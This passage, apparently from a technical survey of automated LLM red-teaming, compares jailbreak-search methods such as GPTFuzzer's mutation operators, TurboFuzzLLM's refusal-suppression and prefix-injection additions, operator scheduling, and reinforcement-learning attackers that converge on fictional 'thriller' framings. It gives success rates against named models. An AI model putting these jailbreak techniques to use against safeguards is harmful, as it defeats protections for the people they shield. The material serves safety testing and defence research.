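GPTFuzzer has five operators, each an instruction to ChatGPT. Yu and colleagues wrote that language models "offer an inherent advantage in terms of diversity". They expected random sampling to let the same operator turn one seed into several distinct templates, and set the temperature to 1.0 to encourage this. Distinct wordings are easy to get, but the neutral chains showed that hundreds of distinct outputs can share a handful of structures.

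Yu and colleagues ran the search against Llama-2-7B-Chat with one operator at a time to find out what each contributed. The last two columns show the share of 100 harmful questions the model answered when they used the search's best template, and when they tried its five best in turn.

| Operator | What the model has to do | Best template | Five best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | Write a different scenario in a similar style | 37% | 55% |
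| Crossover | Merge two templates | 47% | 72% |
| Expand | Add new text at the beginning | 39% | 65% |
| Shorten | Condense the template | 23% | 49% |
| Rephrase | Change the wording but keep the meaning | 32% | 59% |
| All five | Any of the above | 60% | 87% |

The five best human templates reached 47% without any search, so shortening alone added almost nothing. Crossover did best by itself, probably because it can combine tricks that don't work separately, but it can't supply a trick that neither parent has. Generate and expand have more freedom, although a new scenario "in a similar style" will usually keep the old idea, as rephrasing is meant to do.

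The results also suggest that the operators complement each other, since together they beat the best single one by 15 points on the five-template measure. However, Yu and colleagues report only one figure for each setting, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. They measured questions answered, so their results don't show how many attack families each operator found.

The same paper compares GPTFuzzer with Masterkey, an earlier method that rewrites a successful human template using a single instruction and no feedback. Masterkey's results were close to those of the human templates it started from, so fluent rewording on its own evidently added little.

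#### Five additions in TurboFuzzLLM

Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TURBOFUZZLLM*, kept GPTFuzzer's operators and added five. Two of them insert fixed text and need no language model:

- refusal suppression, which adds rules against the usual wording of a refusal;
- prefix injection, which adds the opening of a compliant answer.

A language model carries out the other three. "Expand after" adds new text at the end of a template, whereas GPTFuzzer's version adds it at the beginning. "Transfer" randomly picks one of the ten most successful templates generated so far and shows it to the model beside the original it came from. The operator then asks the model to make the same change to a different template. "Few shots" gives the model, as examples, up to three successful templates descended from the same ancestor as the current one.

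Goel and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time and attacked GPT-4o with 200 HarmBench goals and 4,000 queries. A "successful template" in the table is one that succeeded on at least one goal.

| Version | Goals achieved | Successful templates |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 98% | 38 |
| Without refusal suppression | 69% | 18 |
| Without prefix injection | 83% | 23 |
| Without "expand after" | 95% | 38 |
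| Without "transfer" | 61% | 17 |
| Without "few shots" | 93% | 35 |
| Without all five new operators | 54% | 17 |
| Without learned choice of templates and operators | 76% | 20 |
| Without early stopping | 31% | 5 |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% | 8 |

Removing an operator shows how much of its contribution the others can't replace, which is often more useful than knowing how it performs alone. Removing "expand after" lowered performance by only three points, perhaps because ordinary expansion does nearly the same job. Removing refusal suppression lowered it by 29 points, even though refusal suppression is a fixed piece of text that takes no skill to insert. Like a dictionary entry, it supplies in one step something the rewriting operators seldom produced.

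Removing "transfer", which applies a successful change from one template to others, lowered the success rate even more. However, transfer and inserting the same fixed text everywhere may both make the attacks more alike, so the 38 successful templates could belong to very few families.

The effect of early stopping had little to do with operators. If the search tries every new template on all 200 goals, 4,000 queries cover only 20 templates. TurboFuzzLLM gives up on a template after 20 straight failures, so it can reject up to ten times as many bad templates with the same number of queries. Both systems drop a goal once it has been broken, so a full test gradually takes fewer queries. With five times the query budget, GPTFuzzer rose from 28% to 69%. Before rewriting the operators, a builder should check that the search isn't wasting most of its queries on templates that have already failed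 repeatedly.

### Fluent rewriting and random surface edits

All the operators that use a language model produce ordinary prose, though TurboFuzzLLM adds a few fixed phrases. Random edits to spelling, spacing and capital letters produce text that such a model would hardly ever write. If the model misspelt each word with probability 0.01, independently of the others, it would misspell 20 words in a row with probability 10^−40, while a simple program that scrambles every word would do so every time.

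Telling the model to misspell words would also work, but someone has to think of it first. Random edits can't produce attacks that depend on fluent prose.

Software fuzzers use both kinds of change, and there is reason to do the same with prompts. In the study described earlier, random surface edits overtook a trained attacker on GPT-4.1-mini after 15 tries. Goel and colleagues also reproduce HarmBench results for GCG, PAIR and TAP. GCG uses the target's internals to choose tokens and often produces gibberish, while PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite the prompt.

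Against the open model Zephyr 7B, two versions of GCG achieved 83% and 79% of the goals, about the same as TAP's 83% and better than PAIR's 70%. Against R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, the same two versions achieved less than 1%, while PAIR achieved 58% and TAP 77%. A builder who tested R2D2 only with GCG could have concluded that it was almost unbreakable.

The comparison shows that training against one kind of text can leave a model vulnerable to another, though it doesn't test purely random edits, since GCG chooses its changes with far more information. Random surface edits take almost no compute to generate, but each still uses a query to the target, so it seems sensible to give them a small share of any search that otherwise relies on fluent rewriting.

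### Dividing the tries when there are only a few hundred

Scheduling has to balance using what has worked against trying what has been neglected. One standard method is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. It gives each option a score and picks the highest:

score = *r* + *c* · √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1)).

Here *r* is the option's average reward so far, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries, and *c* sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for options the search has rarely tried and shrinks as it tries them more. Yu and colleagues used the formula to choose seeds, but it works equally well for operators.

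They found that UCB tended to concentrate on one successful template and its descendants. GPTFuzzer's own method therefore arranges the templates in a tree, with the human-written seeds at the top and each new template below its parent. For each mutation, the search does the following:

1. It starts at the root and moves to the child with the highest UCB score, then repeats this further down.
2. At each step, it may stop early with a fixed probability and use the template it has reached. Otherwise it continues to the end of a branch.
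3. It mutates the chosen template and tests the result.
4. If the result succeeds, it calculates a reward and adds it to the record of every template along the path.

The reward for a success depends on the length of the path:

reward = max(*r*₀ − α · length, β),

where *r*₀ is the share of questions answered, α is the penalty for each step and β is a minimum. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, a template that answers 60% of the questions earns 0.3 at the end of a three-step path. At five steps it would earn 0.1, so the minimum raises it to 0.2. Long lines of descent become less attractive, although a success never counts for nothing.

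On Llama-2-7B-Chat, choosing seeds at random gave a five-template success rate of 55%. Taking them in turn gave 59%, UCB 81%, and the tree search 87%. These differences are large for scheduling alone, but they make sense because the budget was small and the seeds were very uneven, with most never having worked on this target. The six-point gap between UCB and the tree search is less convincing without repeated runs. The tree search's penalty is also based on ancestry rather than ideas, so two branches can avoid it while using the same fictional framing.

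#### How a lucky success can starve a better operator

Suppose operator A succeeds on 2% of its tries and operator B on 5%, and the search tries each ten times. There is about an 11% chance that A succeeds at least once and B never does. If A succeeds exactly once in that case, its observed success rate is 10% and B's is zero.

A scheduler that always picks the operator with the higher observed success rate will now use A forever. A's observed rate will fall towards 2% but never reach zero, while B's will stay at zero because B gets no more tries. Over the next 480 tries, A will average about 10 successes, whereas B would have averaged 24.

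Now suppose the builder reserves 20% of the tries and divides them equally between the two operators. B gets at least 48 of the 480 tries, which gives it a 91% chance of at least one success. On average, B's first success comes on its 20th extra try, after about 200 tries in all. B has then succeeded in 1 of 30 tries, or 3.3%, while A's success rate has typically dropped to about 2.4%, so the scheduler switches to B. If A had been the better operator, the reserve would have diverted only 10% of the tries to B.

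UCB also prevents the starvation. With *c* = 1, B gets another turn after three more failures by A. But UCB's second term is so large compared with success rates of 2% and 5% that A would still get more than 40% of the first 500 tries. A smaller *c* would favour B more strongly, but could leave B unused for longer after a bad start.

Each operator's guaranteed share of tries shrinks as the builder adds operators. With ten operators and the same 20% reserve, each is guaranteed only about ten tries in 480, and an operator with a 5% success rate has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in that many. TurboFuzzLLM has a similar setup. It learns which operator suits each original template's descendants, and makes at least 20% of its choices at random from about ten operators. A builder with a small budget may do better to test every operator equally at first, or to leave out near-duplicates.

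#### What AdversaBench's operator figures can support

*AdversaBench* has five operators, which reword the task, add a misleading detail, give the model an adversarial persona, add conflicting requirements, or wrap the task in a jailbreak-style template. It reserves the same 20% of choices for exploration and otherwise reuses the operator with the best record for that type of task. The tasks test reasoning, instruction-following and tool use on a deliberately weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, so a successful attack usually means that the model made an ordinary mistake.

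All 45 tasks eventually produced one. The published operator figures, however, add up to 30 tasks and 46 mutations:

| Operator | Uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading detail | 16 | 56% |
| Persona | 13 | 62% |
| Conflicting requirements | 11 | 64% |
| Rewording | 4 | 100% |
| Jailbreak template | 2 | 100% |

The program used the operator with the lowest overall success rate most often. The starvation problem could explain this, but so could the mix of tasks, because all nine of the misleading detail's successes came on reasoning and tool use. There were too few tries to tell which. A guaranteed 4% of 46 mutations is fewer than two, which is about what the jailbreak template got.

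*AdversaBench* also reports three sequences that succeeded every time: conflicting requirements followed by a jailbreak template, the persona used twice, and a misleading detail followed by conflicting requirements. It interprets these as signs that the scheduler had found a reasonable order, and proposes learning the order for each type of task. But 46 mutations on 30 tasks include at most 16 transitions between operators, spread over 25 possible pairs. The first sequence can have occurred at most twice, because the program used the jailbreak template only twice. These results justify a larger experiment, but there are too few of them to base a schedule on.

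### Dividing the tries when there are millions

Fuzzers get enough feedback to learn good schedules for how often to use each mutation operator, yet even for them a nearly uniform schedule has been hard to beat. AFL picks its havoc edits at random with equal probability, except that deletion is listed twice because experience suggested it was useful.

MOPT, which Chenyang Lyu and colleagues published in 2019, was the first general attempt to learn the probability of choosing each operator during a run. It uses particle swarm optimisation, in which each of several candidate sets of probabilities moves towards the best settings that it and the others have found. Jauernig and colleagues point out that MOPT's original bug-finding test used 100 seed files per program and ran only once. They repeated the comparison with ten runs of 24 hours on ten programs, and MOPT covered fewer jumps between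 blocks of code than plain AFL in nearly all of them.

Their own scheduler, DARWIN, uses an evolution strategy. It works with lists that mark each operator as on or off:

1. It starts with five lists.
2. It makes four copies of each list and switches one randomly chosen operator on or off in each copy.
3. It fuzzes with each copy for a while and counts the new paths found.
4. For each original list, it keeps whichever of the five versions found the most, and repeats.

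DARWIN covered 1.7% more jumps than AFL on average and 6.8% more than MOPT. It found 20 different bugs across all runs, while AFL found 12. It needed about 1,490 mutations for each advance in coverage, compared with AFL's 1,980.

MOPT needed about 1,480, so it chose operators as well as DARWIN did. It lost because its calculations slowed it down, and DARWIN ran 48% more inputs per second. Jauernig and colleagues also found that MOPT used only eight of the 15 operators, which they think was a programming error. The scheduler's speed would matter much less for a language-model attacker, because its arithmetic takes almost no time compared with a model call, but it is difficult to learn anything there from a few hundred tries.

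A fixed schedule doesn't easily solve that problem. When Jauernig and colleagues took the best list of operator probabilities from the end of a DARWIN run and used it unchanged throughout a new run on the same program, it covered less than AFL's equal probabilities on seven of the ten programs. Apparently, different edits help late in a search than at the start, so copying operator weights from a finished attack search could make the next one worse.

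#### Giving the right operator credit

When a stack contains several kinds of edit and the result reaches new code, the fuzzer can't determine which kind was responsible. Koike and colleagues solved this in SLOPT by using only one kind of edit in each stack. On ten programs, this approach covered about as much code as the usual mixture.

SLOPT chooses both the kind of edit and the size of the stack with Thompson sampling. For each option, it keeps a range of plausible success rates, draws one rate at random from each range, and uses the option with the highest draw. A rarely tried option has a wide range, so SLOPT still picks it occasionally. In a preliminary test of eight such methods, Thompson sampling scored 98.8 on average, where 100 means matching the best fuzzer on every program. UCB scored 93.8 and unmodified AFL++ 89.4. Koike and colleagues suggest that UCB can perform poorly because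 rewards become rarer as fewer discoveries remain.

In the main test, SLOPT gained more coverage than AFL++ on all ten programs, by about 7% on average. The average counts only code that the starting files hadn't reached, so it isn't comparable with DARWIN's 1.7%. The evidence on bugs was weaker. SLOPT found 48 different bugs across all runs, against 45 for AFL++, and the difference wasn't statistically significant on any program.

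#### Plain havoc as the baseline

*One Fuzzing Strategy to Rule Them All* (2022) makes the best-known case for leaving havoc unchanged, or nearly so. Wu and colleagues summarize its finding as havoc largely outperforming other fuzzing strategies. The paper also improved havoc by adding a scheduler, HavocMAB, that chooses the stack size and whether to use unit or chunk edits. HavocMAB covered 11.1% more jumps on average than plain havoc. It even slightly outperformed QSYM, a fuzzer that works out which inputs would satisfy a program's checks, although QSYM used three parallel threads.

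Koike and colleagues later added HavocMAB to AFL++, which already included MOPT, and ran each scheduler 30 times on ten programs. HavocMAB's average gain was about 3%, most of it from two programs, and on five others its result was within 0.2% of the baseline. MOPT averaged slightly below AFL++ and was significantly worse on four programs. These results suggest that a scheduler's gain on one set of targets poorly predicts its gain on another. They don't refute the 11.1% from the original study, which used different programs and a different underlying fuzzer. Any scheduler for an attack search should have to beat a random choice of operators, with the same number of queries and several runs of each.

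### The most that scheduling can gain

The small gains are less surprising once the limit is written down. Suppose a search has *K* operators, and from a given seed operator *i* proposes a certain attack family with probability *pᵢ*. If the search uses operator *i* for a share *wᵢ* of its tries, the family's overall probability is

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w_K p_K*.

Since the shares add up to 1, *p* can never exceed the largest *pᵢ*. Equal shares give at least 1/*K* of that value, so perfect scheduling can make *p* at most *K* times what it is with equal shares.

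GPTFuzzer has five operators. If using them equally produces a given family once in a million tries, the best possible schedule produces it at most five times in a million, so a search of 800 queries has at most a 0.4% chance of producing it. In the earlier example, giving 5% of the tries to a suitable new operator made such a family about 500 times as likely. Choosing seeds well can lead the search to better starting points, but the existing operators still have to produce them.

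Choosing operators well can help more when edits are stacked. If a family needs a particular sequence of *k* operators in one stack, the limit on the gain becomes *K*^*k*, or 125 for three steps with five operators. This may be one reason why learning sequences can help, even though it adds no new edits. MuoFuzz, the fuzzer introduced in *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing*, learns which operators work well after which, and it covered more code than both AFL++ and MOPT. This result is in slight tension with Koike and colleagues' assumption that edits in a stack mostly work independently, though both could be right for different programs.

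DARWIN ran into this limit on FuzzBench, Google's standard set of test programs. It did clearly worse than plain AFL on two of the 19 programs, both parsers that need well-formed input. Jauernig and colleagues explain that DARWIN doesn't improve how the fuzzer generates files, so both fuzzers mostly produced malformed ones and AFL produced them faster. Testing those parsers well required a mutation operator that follows their grammar.

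TurboFuzzLLM's results support the same conclusion. Removing its learned scheduling led to a drop of 22 points, and removing its new operators led to a drop of 44. Scheduling helps, particularly when seeds or operators differ a lot in quality, but it only redistributes effort among the kinds of change that the builder supplied. When a search stops finding new families, adding an operator that makes a different kind of change is a better use of time than adjusting how often the search uses the old ones.

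## Training the attacker by reinforcement learning

Unlike scheduling, reinforcement learning changes the operator itself. The attacker model writes many attacks, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues, reinforcement learning produced far stronger attackers than removing a model's refusals did.

But a model's probabilities add up to 1, so when training makes one attack family more likely, it makes the rest less likely overall. If the reward counts only success, nothing prevents training from eliminating a family that works slightly less often than the best one.

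### What the reward does to the attacker's output

Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the starting model writes attack *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability after training. Let *r*(*y*) be the attack's average reward, which is its success rate if a success earns 1 and a failure 0. Most training methods also charge a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

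KL(*q*, *p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) ln(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)).

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Training then tries to maximise

*J*(*q*) = Σ *q*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β KL(*q*, *p*),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The typicality-bias calculation used the solution without proving it, but the proof is short. Define

*q**(*y*) = *p*(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

with *Z* chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(*q**(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. Putting that into *J* cancels the starting probabilities and leaves

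*J*(*q*) = β ln *Z* − β KL(*q*, *q**).

The first term doesn't depend on *q*, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *q**, so *q** is the best distribution.

Suppose the attacker initially uses only two families of attack, equally often, and that every attack in family A succeeds 60% of the time and every attack in family B 40% of the time. At the optimum, the ratio of A to B is exp(0.2/β).

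| β | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.005 | almost 100% | about 4 × 10^−18 |

In the last row B has vanished for practical purposes, although it still breaks the target two times in five.

A stronger penalty also preserves the starting model's habits, so it isn't a simple fix. If A starts at 1% of the output and B at 99%, β = 0.1 leaves A at only 7%, while β = 0.005 again gives A all of the output. An even split needs a β of about 0.044, which the builder could calculate only by knowing both success rates in advance.

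Because the formula multiplies the starting probability, a family that starts at exactly zero stays there. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the converse, that every output with some probability at the start keeps some at the optimum, and presents this as protection against mode collapse. The protection is weak, because a probability of 4 × 10^−18 also satisfies this guarantee. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss of diversity as the result of optimising this objective correctly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective, and notes that the penalty only resists it and needs careful tuning.

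The result is different if each attack either always works or never does. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that training to the optimum then multiplies the probability of every working attack by the same factor. Suppose 4.9% of an attacker's output is working fictional framings, 0.1% is working requests in code, and the rest fails. With a weak penalty, the optimum is about 98% fiction and 2% code. Fiction still dominates, but finding a working request in code now takes about 50 tries on average instead of 1,000. Whether reinforcement learning makes rare families harder to find therefore depends on how unequal the success rates are, and on how training behaves before it reaches the optimum.

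Real training usually stops well short of the optimum. In a simplified model of the training process, there is no penalty, and each family's share grows or shrinks at a percentage rate equal to its success rate minus the attacker's average. After training for time *t*, the shares are proportional to *p*(*y*) · exp(*t* · *r*(*y*)), the same as the optimum under a penalty of β = 1/*t*. Stopping early therefore acts like a stronger penalty, and training for longer keeps narrowing the output.

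### An early case: 78% of questions about being invisible

Perez and colleagues encountered this in 2022. They used versions of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, as both attacker and target, and the attacker had to write questions that drew offensive replies. Without any training for this task, it wrote 500,000 questions, and a classifier labeled the replies to 3.7% of them as offensive.

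They then fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had worked and trained it further with reinforcement learning. They included a drift penalty to stop the attacker from settling on one high-scoring output. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of all questions contained the word "invisible". Most were presumably variations on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

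The strongest penalty (β of about 0.67) produced questions about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers. It was not much stronger than the weakest, which put 30% of the weight on the penalty and 70% on the reward (β of about 0.43).

Those values don't transfer to another attacker, because β only has meaning relative to the size of the reward. Perez and colleagues' reward was −ln(1 − *c*), where *c* is the classifier's confidence that the reply was offensive. A reply at 50% confidence received about 0.7 and one at 99% about 4.6, so questions that reliably drew blatant insults were rewarded far more than questions that drew borderline replies. With a reward that can't exceed 1, the same β would hold the attacker much closer to its starting point.

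### How GRPO treats a new attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues used a newer method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each goal, the attacker writes a group of attacks, and training compares each attack with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes the attack's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. With 4 successes in a group of 16, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58.

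A success scores +1.73 whether it is the thousandth attack written as a crime novel or the first attack of its kind. Suppose the 16 attacks are five thrillers with three successes, four coded requests with one success, and seven others that all fail. The thrillers' scores add up to about +4.0 and the coded requests' to zero, because three failures cancel one success. A family gains only if it succeeds more often than the group average, so the coded requests gain nothing overall, even though the one that worked may be the most valuable result in the group.

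As the attacker improves, the scoring penalizes new families of attack more heavily. When 15 of 16 attacks succeed, each success scores only +0.26 and the one failure scores −3.87. A new family often fails on its first few tries, so late in training those tries receive the lowest scores the method can produce.

If all 16 attacks succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing from the group. A new idea would be most useful for goals that no attack family the attacker has learned can achieve, but those goals have no effect on training until some attack succeeds.

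Small samples also put rare families at a disadvantage. A family that makes up 1% of the output appears in only about 15% of groups of 16. Training can't reinforce it directly in the other groups, however effective the family is. Early luck can also lead training to favor one of two equally good families, much as it can leave an operator rarely tried.

### Thrillers and crime novels

To see what their GRPO-trained attacker had learned, Bullwinkel and colleagues had it write eight attacks for each test goal. It almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel and varied only the phrasing, whether the goal was identity theft or spreading a false news story to cause panic. Two existing remedies that act on the variety of individual tokens did not restore different strategies.

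Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this lack of variety to the reward, since GRPO reinforces whichever framing reliably works and does not reward trying alternatives. Their drift penalty of β = 0.1 evidently did not prevent it. The instructions may also have contributed, because the reward included a score for following the assigned strategy, and they did not try training with several sets of instructions. They measured variety only in trained attackers, so their figures show that these attackers were narrow but not how much variety was lost in training.

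A narrow attacker is a particular problem when a defender learns from it. Bullwinkel and colleagues alternately trained a Qwen2.5-7B defender and a 14B attacker. The table shows the share of attack prompts in four test sets that still produced harmful content, so lower is better. The last column shows results for AdvGame, the method from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which started from the same defender but trained both sides differently.

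| Test set | Before training | After GRPO training | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% | 10.3% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

Training removed at least three quarters of the failures on three sets but only 39% of those on DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Replacing a 7B attacker with the stronger 14B one cut the failure rate on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%, but on DAN only from 25.7% to 24.0%.

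Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the weakness. This is plausible, and AdvGame's result shows that the same starting model can do much better on DAN. But they didn't train a second defender against a more varied attacker with everything else unchanged, so other differences between the methods could be responsible. They kept the version of the defender from the point where the attacker stopped improving, because further training might fit the defender too closely to a few strategies.

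### Measuring the loss against the untrained attacker

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce the narrowing and added the missing baseline. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The attacker's instructions included the goal and a statement that this was an authorised safety test, but no suggested strategies.

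Each round had two attacker updates followed by one defender update. For each attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 goals and was trained with GRPO, with success as the only reward. The defender update used some of the successful attacks to teach the defender to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer. Tava did three runs of 12 rounds each and generated 110,592 training attacks in all.

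After each attacker update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals outside the training set. For each goal *b*, let *d_b* be the average embedding distance between pairs of valid attacks. The retained spread is

Σ *d_b*(trained attacker) / Σ *d_b*(untrained attacker),

so a value of 1 means no change, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone. Before training, Tava decided to count diversity as reduced only if the whole 95% interval lay below 0.75 and the attacks still worked.

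The table gives the results of the three runs. First-try success is the share of the 26 goals on which the first attack worked against the original defender, so changes in the defender don't affect it. The last two rows come from the final update, and the spread figures from separate checks at the end of each round.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained spread, round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
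| Retained spread, round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Retained spread, round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Round 12, matched for attack length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-try success, untrained | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-try success, trained | 73% | 58% | 81% |
| Fictional or hypothetical framing, share of successes | 79% | 63% | 32% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. The share of near-identical pairs of attacks also rose, from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%.

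Variety rose early in Runs 1 and 2. Run 1's spread reached 1.41 after its first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and Run 2's reached 1.66 after its second. At round 4, Run 1 had raised first-try success to 42% without losing any spread, so a builder who saves the attacker after every update might find an intermediate version that is both stronger and at least as varied. Neither of the other two runs had produced such a version at round 4. Run 3 had lost a fifth of its spread, and Run 2 had lost less but succeeded on only 4% of first tries.

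#### Which families took over

Across the runs, fictional and hypothetical framing accounted for none of the untrained attacker's successes, 14% of successes early in training, and 63% over the last three updates. The share that asked for the content in another format, such as a list or translation, fell from 65% to 16%. Disguised requests and claims of authority almost disappeared.

The starting figures come from 20 successes, so "none" is compatible with a true share of up to about 14%. Training probably increased the share of a family of attacks that the attacker already used occasionally. Software assigned the labels by matching each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions.

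Runs 1 and 3 ended with the same retained spread but very different mixtures of families. Fiction made up 79% of Run 1's successes, while nearly all of Run 3's successes came from four families, each with a share between 17% and 32%. Embedding distance alone would not have shown this difference, though some disagreement between spread and mixture is expected because they were measured on different goals and only the mixture is limited to successes.

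#### What else could explain the loss

Some of the measured loss occurs because the attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer attacks tend to sit closer together in the encoder's space even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss shrank from 37–39% to 28–32%, and all three intervals extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1. This correction is rough because almost all the later attacks in two of the runs fell into the longest group, which had no upper length limit.

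The study had no comparison arms, such as a run against a fixed defender or one with a different reward or training method, so it can't show which part of the set-up caused the narrowing. The defender may never have learned to refuse crime novels, because it learned from at most 64 successful attacks per round, while the attacker was producing about 620 per update by the end. Had it learned to refuse them, crime novels would have become less rewarding for the attacker. The classifier used as the judge could also have contributed to the narrowing. If it marks fictional answers as harmful too readily, training will favour fiction even if the defender isn't especially weak to it.

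Tava also chose when to stop after seeing that the spread had fallen far enough in all three runs, so the final intervals look more certain than they are. Run 1 had earlier recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. Because the runs agree, the loss is unlikely to be a fluke for these models and goals, but its exact size is less certain.

### Does training extend what a model can reach?

If reinforcement learning only changes how often a model produces attacks it could already write, it can't add a missing family of attacks. Researchers argued throughout 2025 and 2026 about whether that is all it does, mostly using maths and programming problems, where software can check the answers. Their usual measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If training has only made a model more reliable, it should beat its original version when *k* is small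 and lose that lead as *k* grows.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the starting models overtook the trained ones when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one maths test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the starting model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that they resembled what it already tended to write. Adding a weak drift penalty lowered coverage at 128 tries. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, expanded what the student could solve.

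The main counterclaim came from ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for much longer. *CoScale-RL* (2026) reports ProRL's claim that this extends the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote the ProRL paper, tested ProRL models with 1,024 to 16,384 tries per problem. The second version solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but lost 175 that the starting model had solved. Overall, every model they compared lost more problems than it gained, though the margin was small for several of the larger ones.

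#### The replies

Several later studies report that reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions using a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 within 64 tries and the starting model solved 77. On maths problems without the tool, both solved 84. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training lets a model solve more tasks when those tasks need a chain of dependent steps. Their evidence is weak, because the trained model solved only five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

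*KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better in two tries than its starting model did in 16. Re-weighting could produce that result too. For example, if training raised the chance of success per try from 5% to 40%, the trained agent would have a 64% chance of succeeding within two tries, compared with 56% for the starting model within 16. A model that fails a problem 16 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 17% on it.

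Some of the evidence against expansion is no stronger than the evidence for it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its answer "decisive" after the share of problems solved within 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3% in an experiment that cost about three dollars. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the whole drop could come from one problem.

The training objective may matter more than the use of reinforcement learning. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the objective and, in most tests, improved on the starting model even when both were allowed a very large number of tries, which standard GRPO did not. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) found that rewarding correct answers helped much more than making a model's most likely answers more frequent without checking whether they are right, which brought only limited gains. *On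 Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) suggests distinguishing the two by where training samples, since staying close to the starting model only re-weights what is already accessible, while sampling outside its likely outputs can add something new.

#### What the dispute means for an attacker

With a budget of a few hundred queries, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. On one graph-colouring puzzle that Wu and colleagues tested, the starting model solved none of the problems on the first try, 37% within 512 tries and 90% within 4,096. The ProRL model solved 88% on the first try. The starting model could already solve most of these problems given enough tries, but a search with 800 queries would have missed many of them. Re-weighting can therefore produce attacks that are new to the builder, even if it adds no outputs that the model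 couldn't already produce.

For that to happen, the attacker has to stumble on the family during training. Each of Tava's runs generated 36,864 training attacks. A family with a probability of one in a million would have had less than a 4% chance of appearing even once. At one in 10,000 it would almost certainly have appeared, but if only a quarter of its attacks worked, there would still have been a 40% chance of no success to reinforce. (These figures assume that the probability stays constant, whereas training may already be lowering it.)

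Fine-tuning the starting model on examples first is a more direct way to add a family it lacks, but the examples have to be good and numerous enough. Wu and colleagues found that imitating a large set of worked solutions maintained or widened coverage on all six of their maths tests. But when Zhai and colleagues used only 200 expert examples, coverage of the chained questions fell from 77 to 73.

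Multi-message attacks resemble Zhai and colleagues' chained searches because each message depends on the target's last reply. Training may therefore expand what an attacker can discover more in these attacks than in single-message ones, but the evidence from search questions is too weak to rely on.

Like any count of broken requests, pass@*k* also doesn't measure repetition. In Tava's runs, the share of goals broken within eight tries rose from 15–23% to 100%, while the attacker lost more than a third of its spread. To see both the gain in reach and the loss of spread, a builder can give the untrained and trained attackers the same number of queries and list the working families that both found, that only the trained one found, and that only the untrained one found. If the untrained attacker found any that the trained one missed, it should keep a share of the search.

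## Keeping the attacks varied

Keeping the untrained attacker in the search preserves families of attacks that training would have removed, but it doesn't make them stronger. Other remedies change the training, or which attacks the search keeps, so that the attacker can improve without converging on one kind of attack. These remedies all need a working definition of "different", and they often fail because attacks meet it without differing in any way that matters to a red team.

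### Rewards for being different

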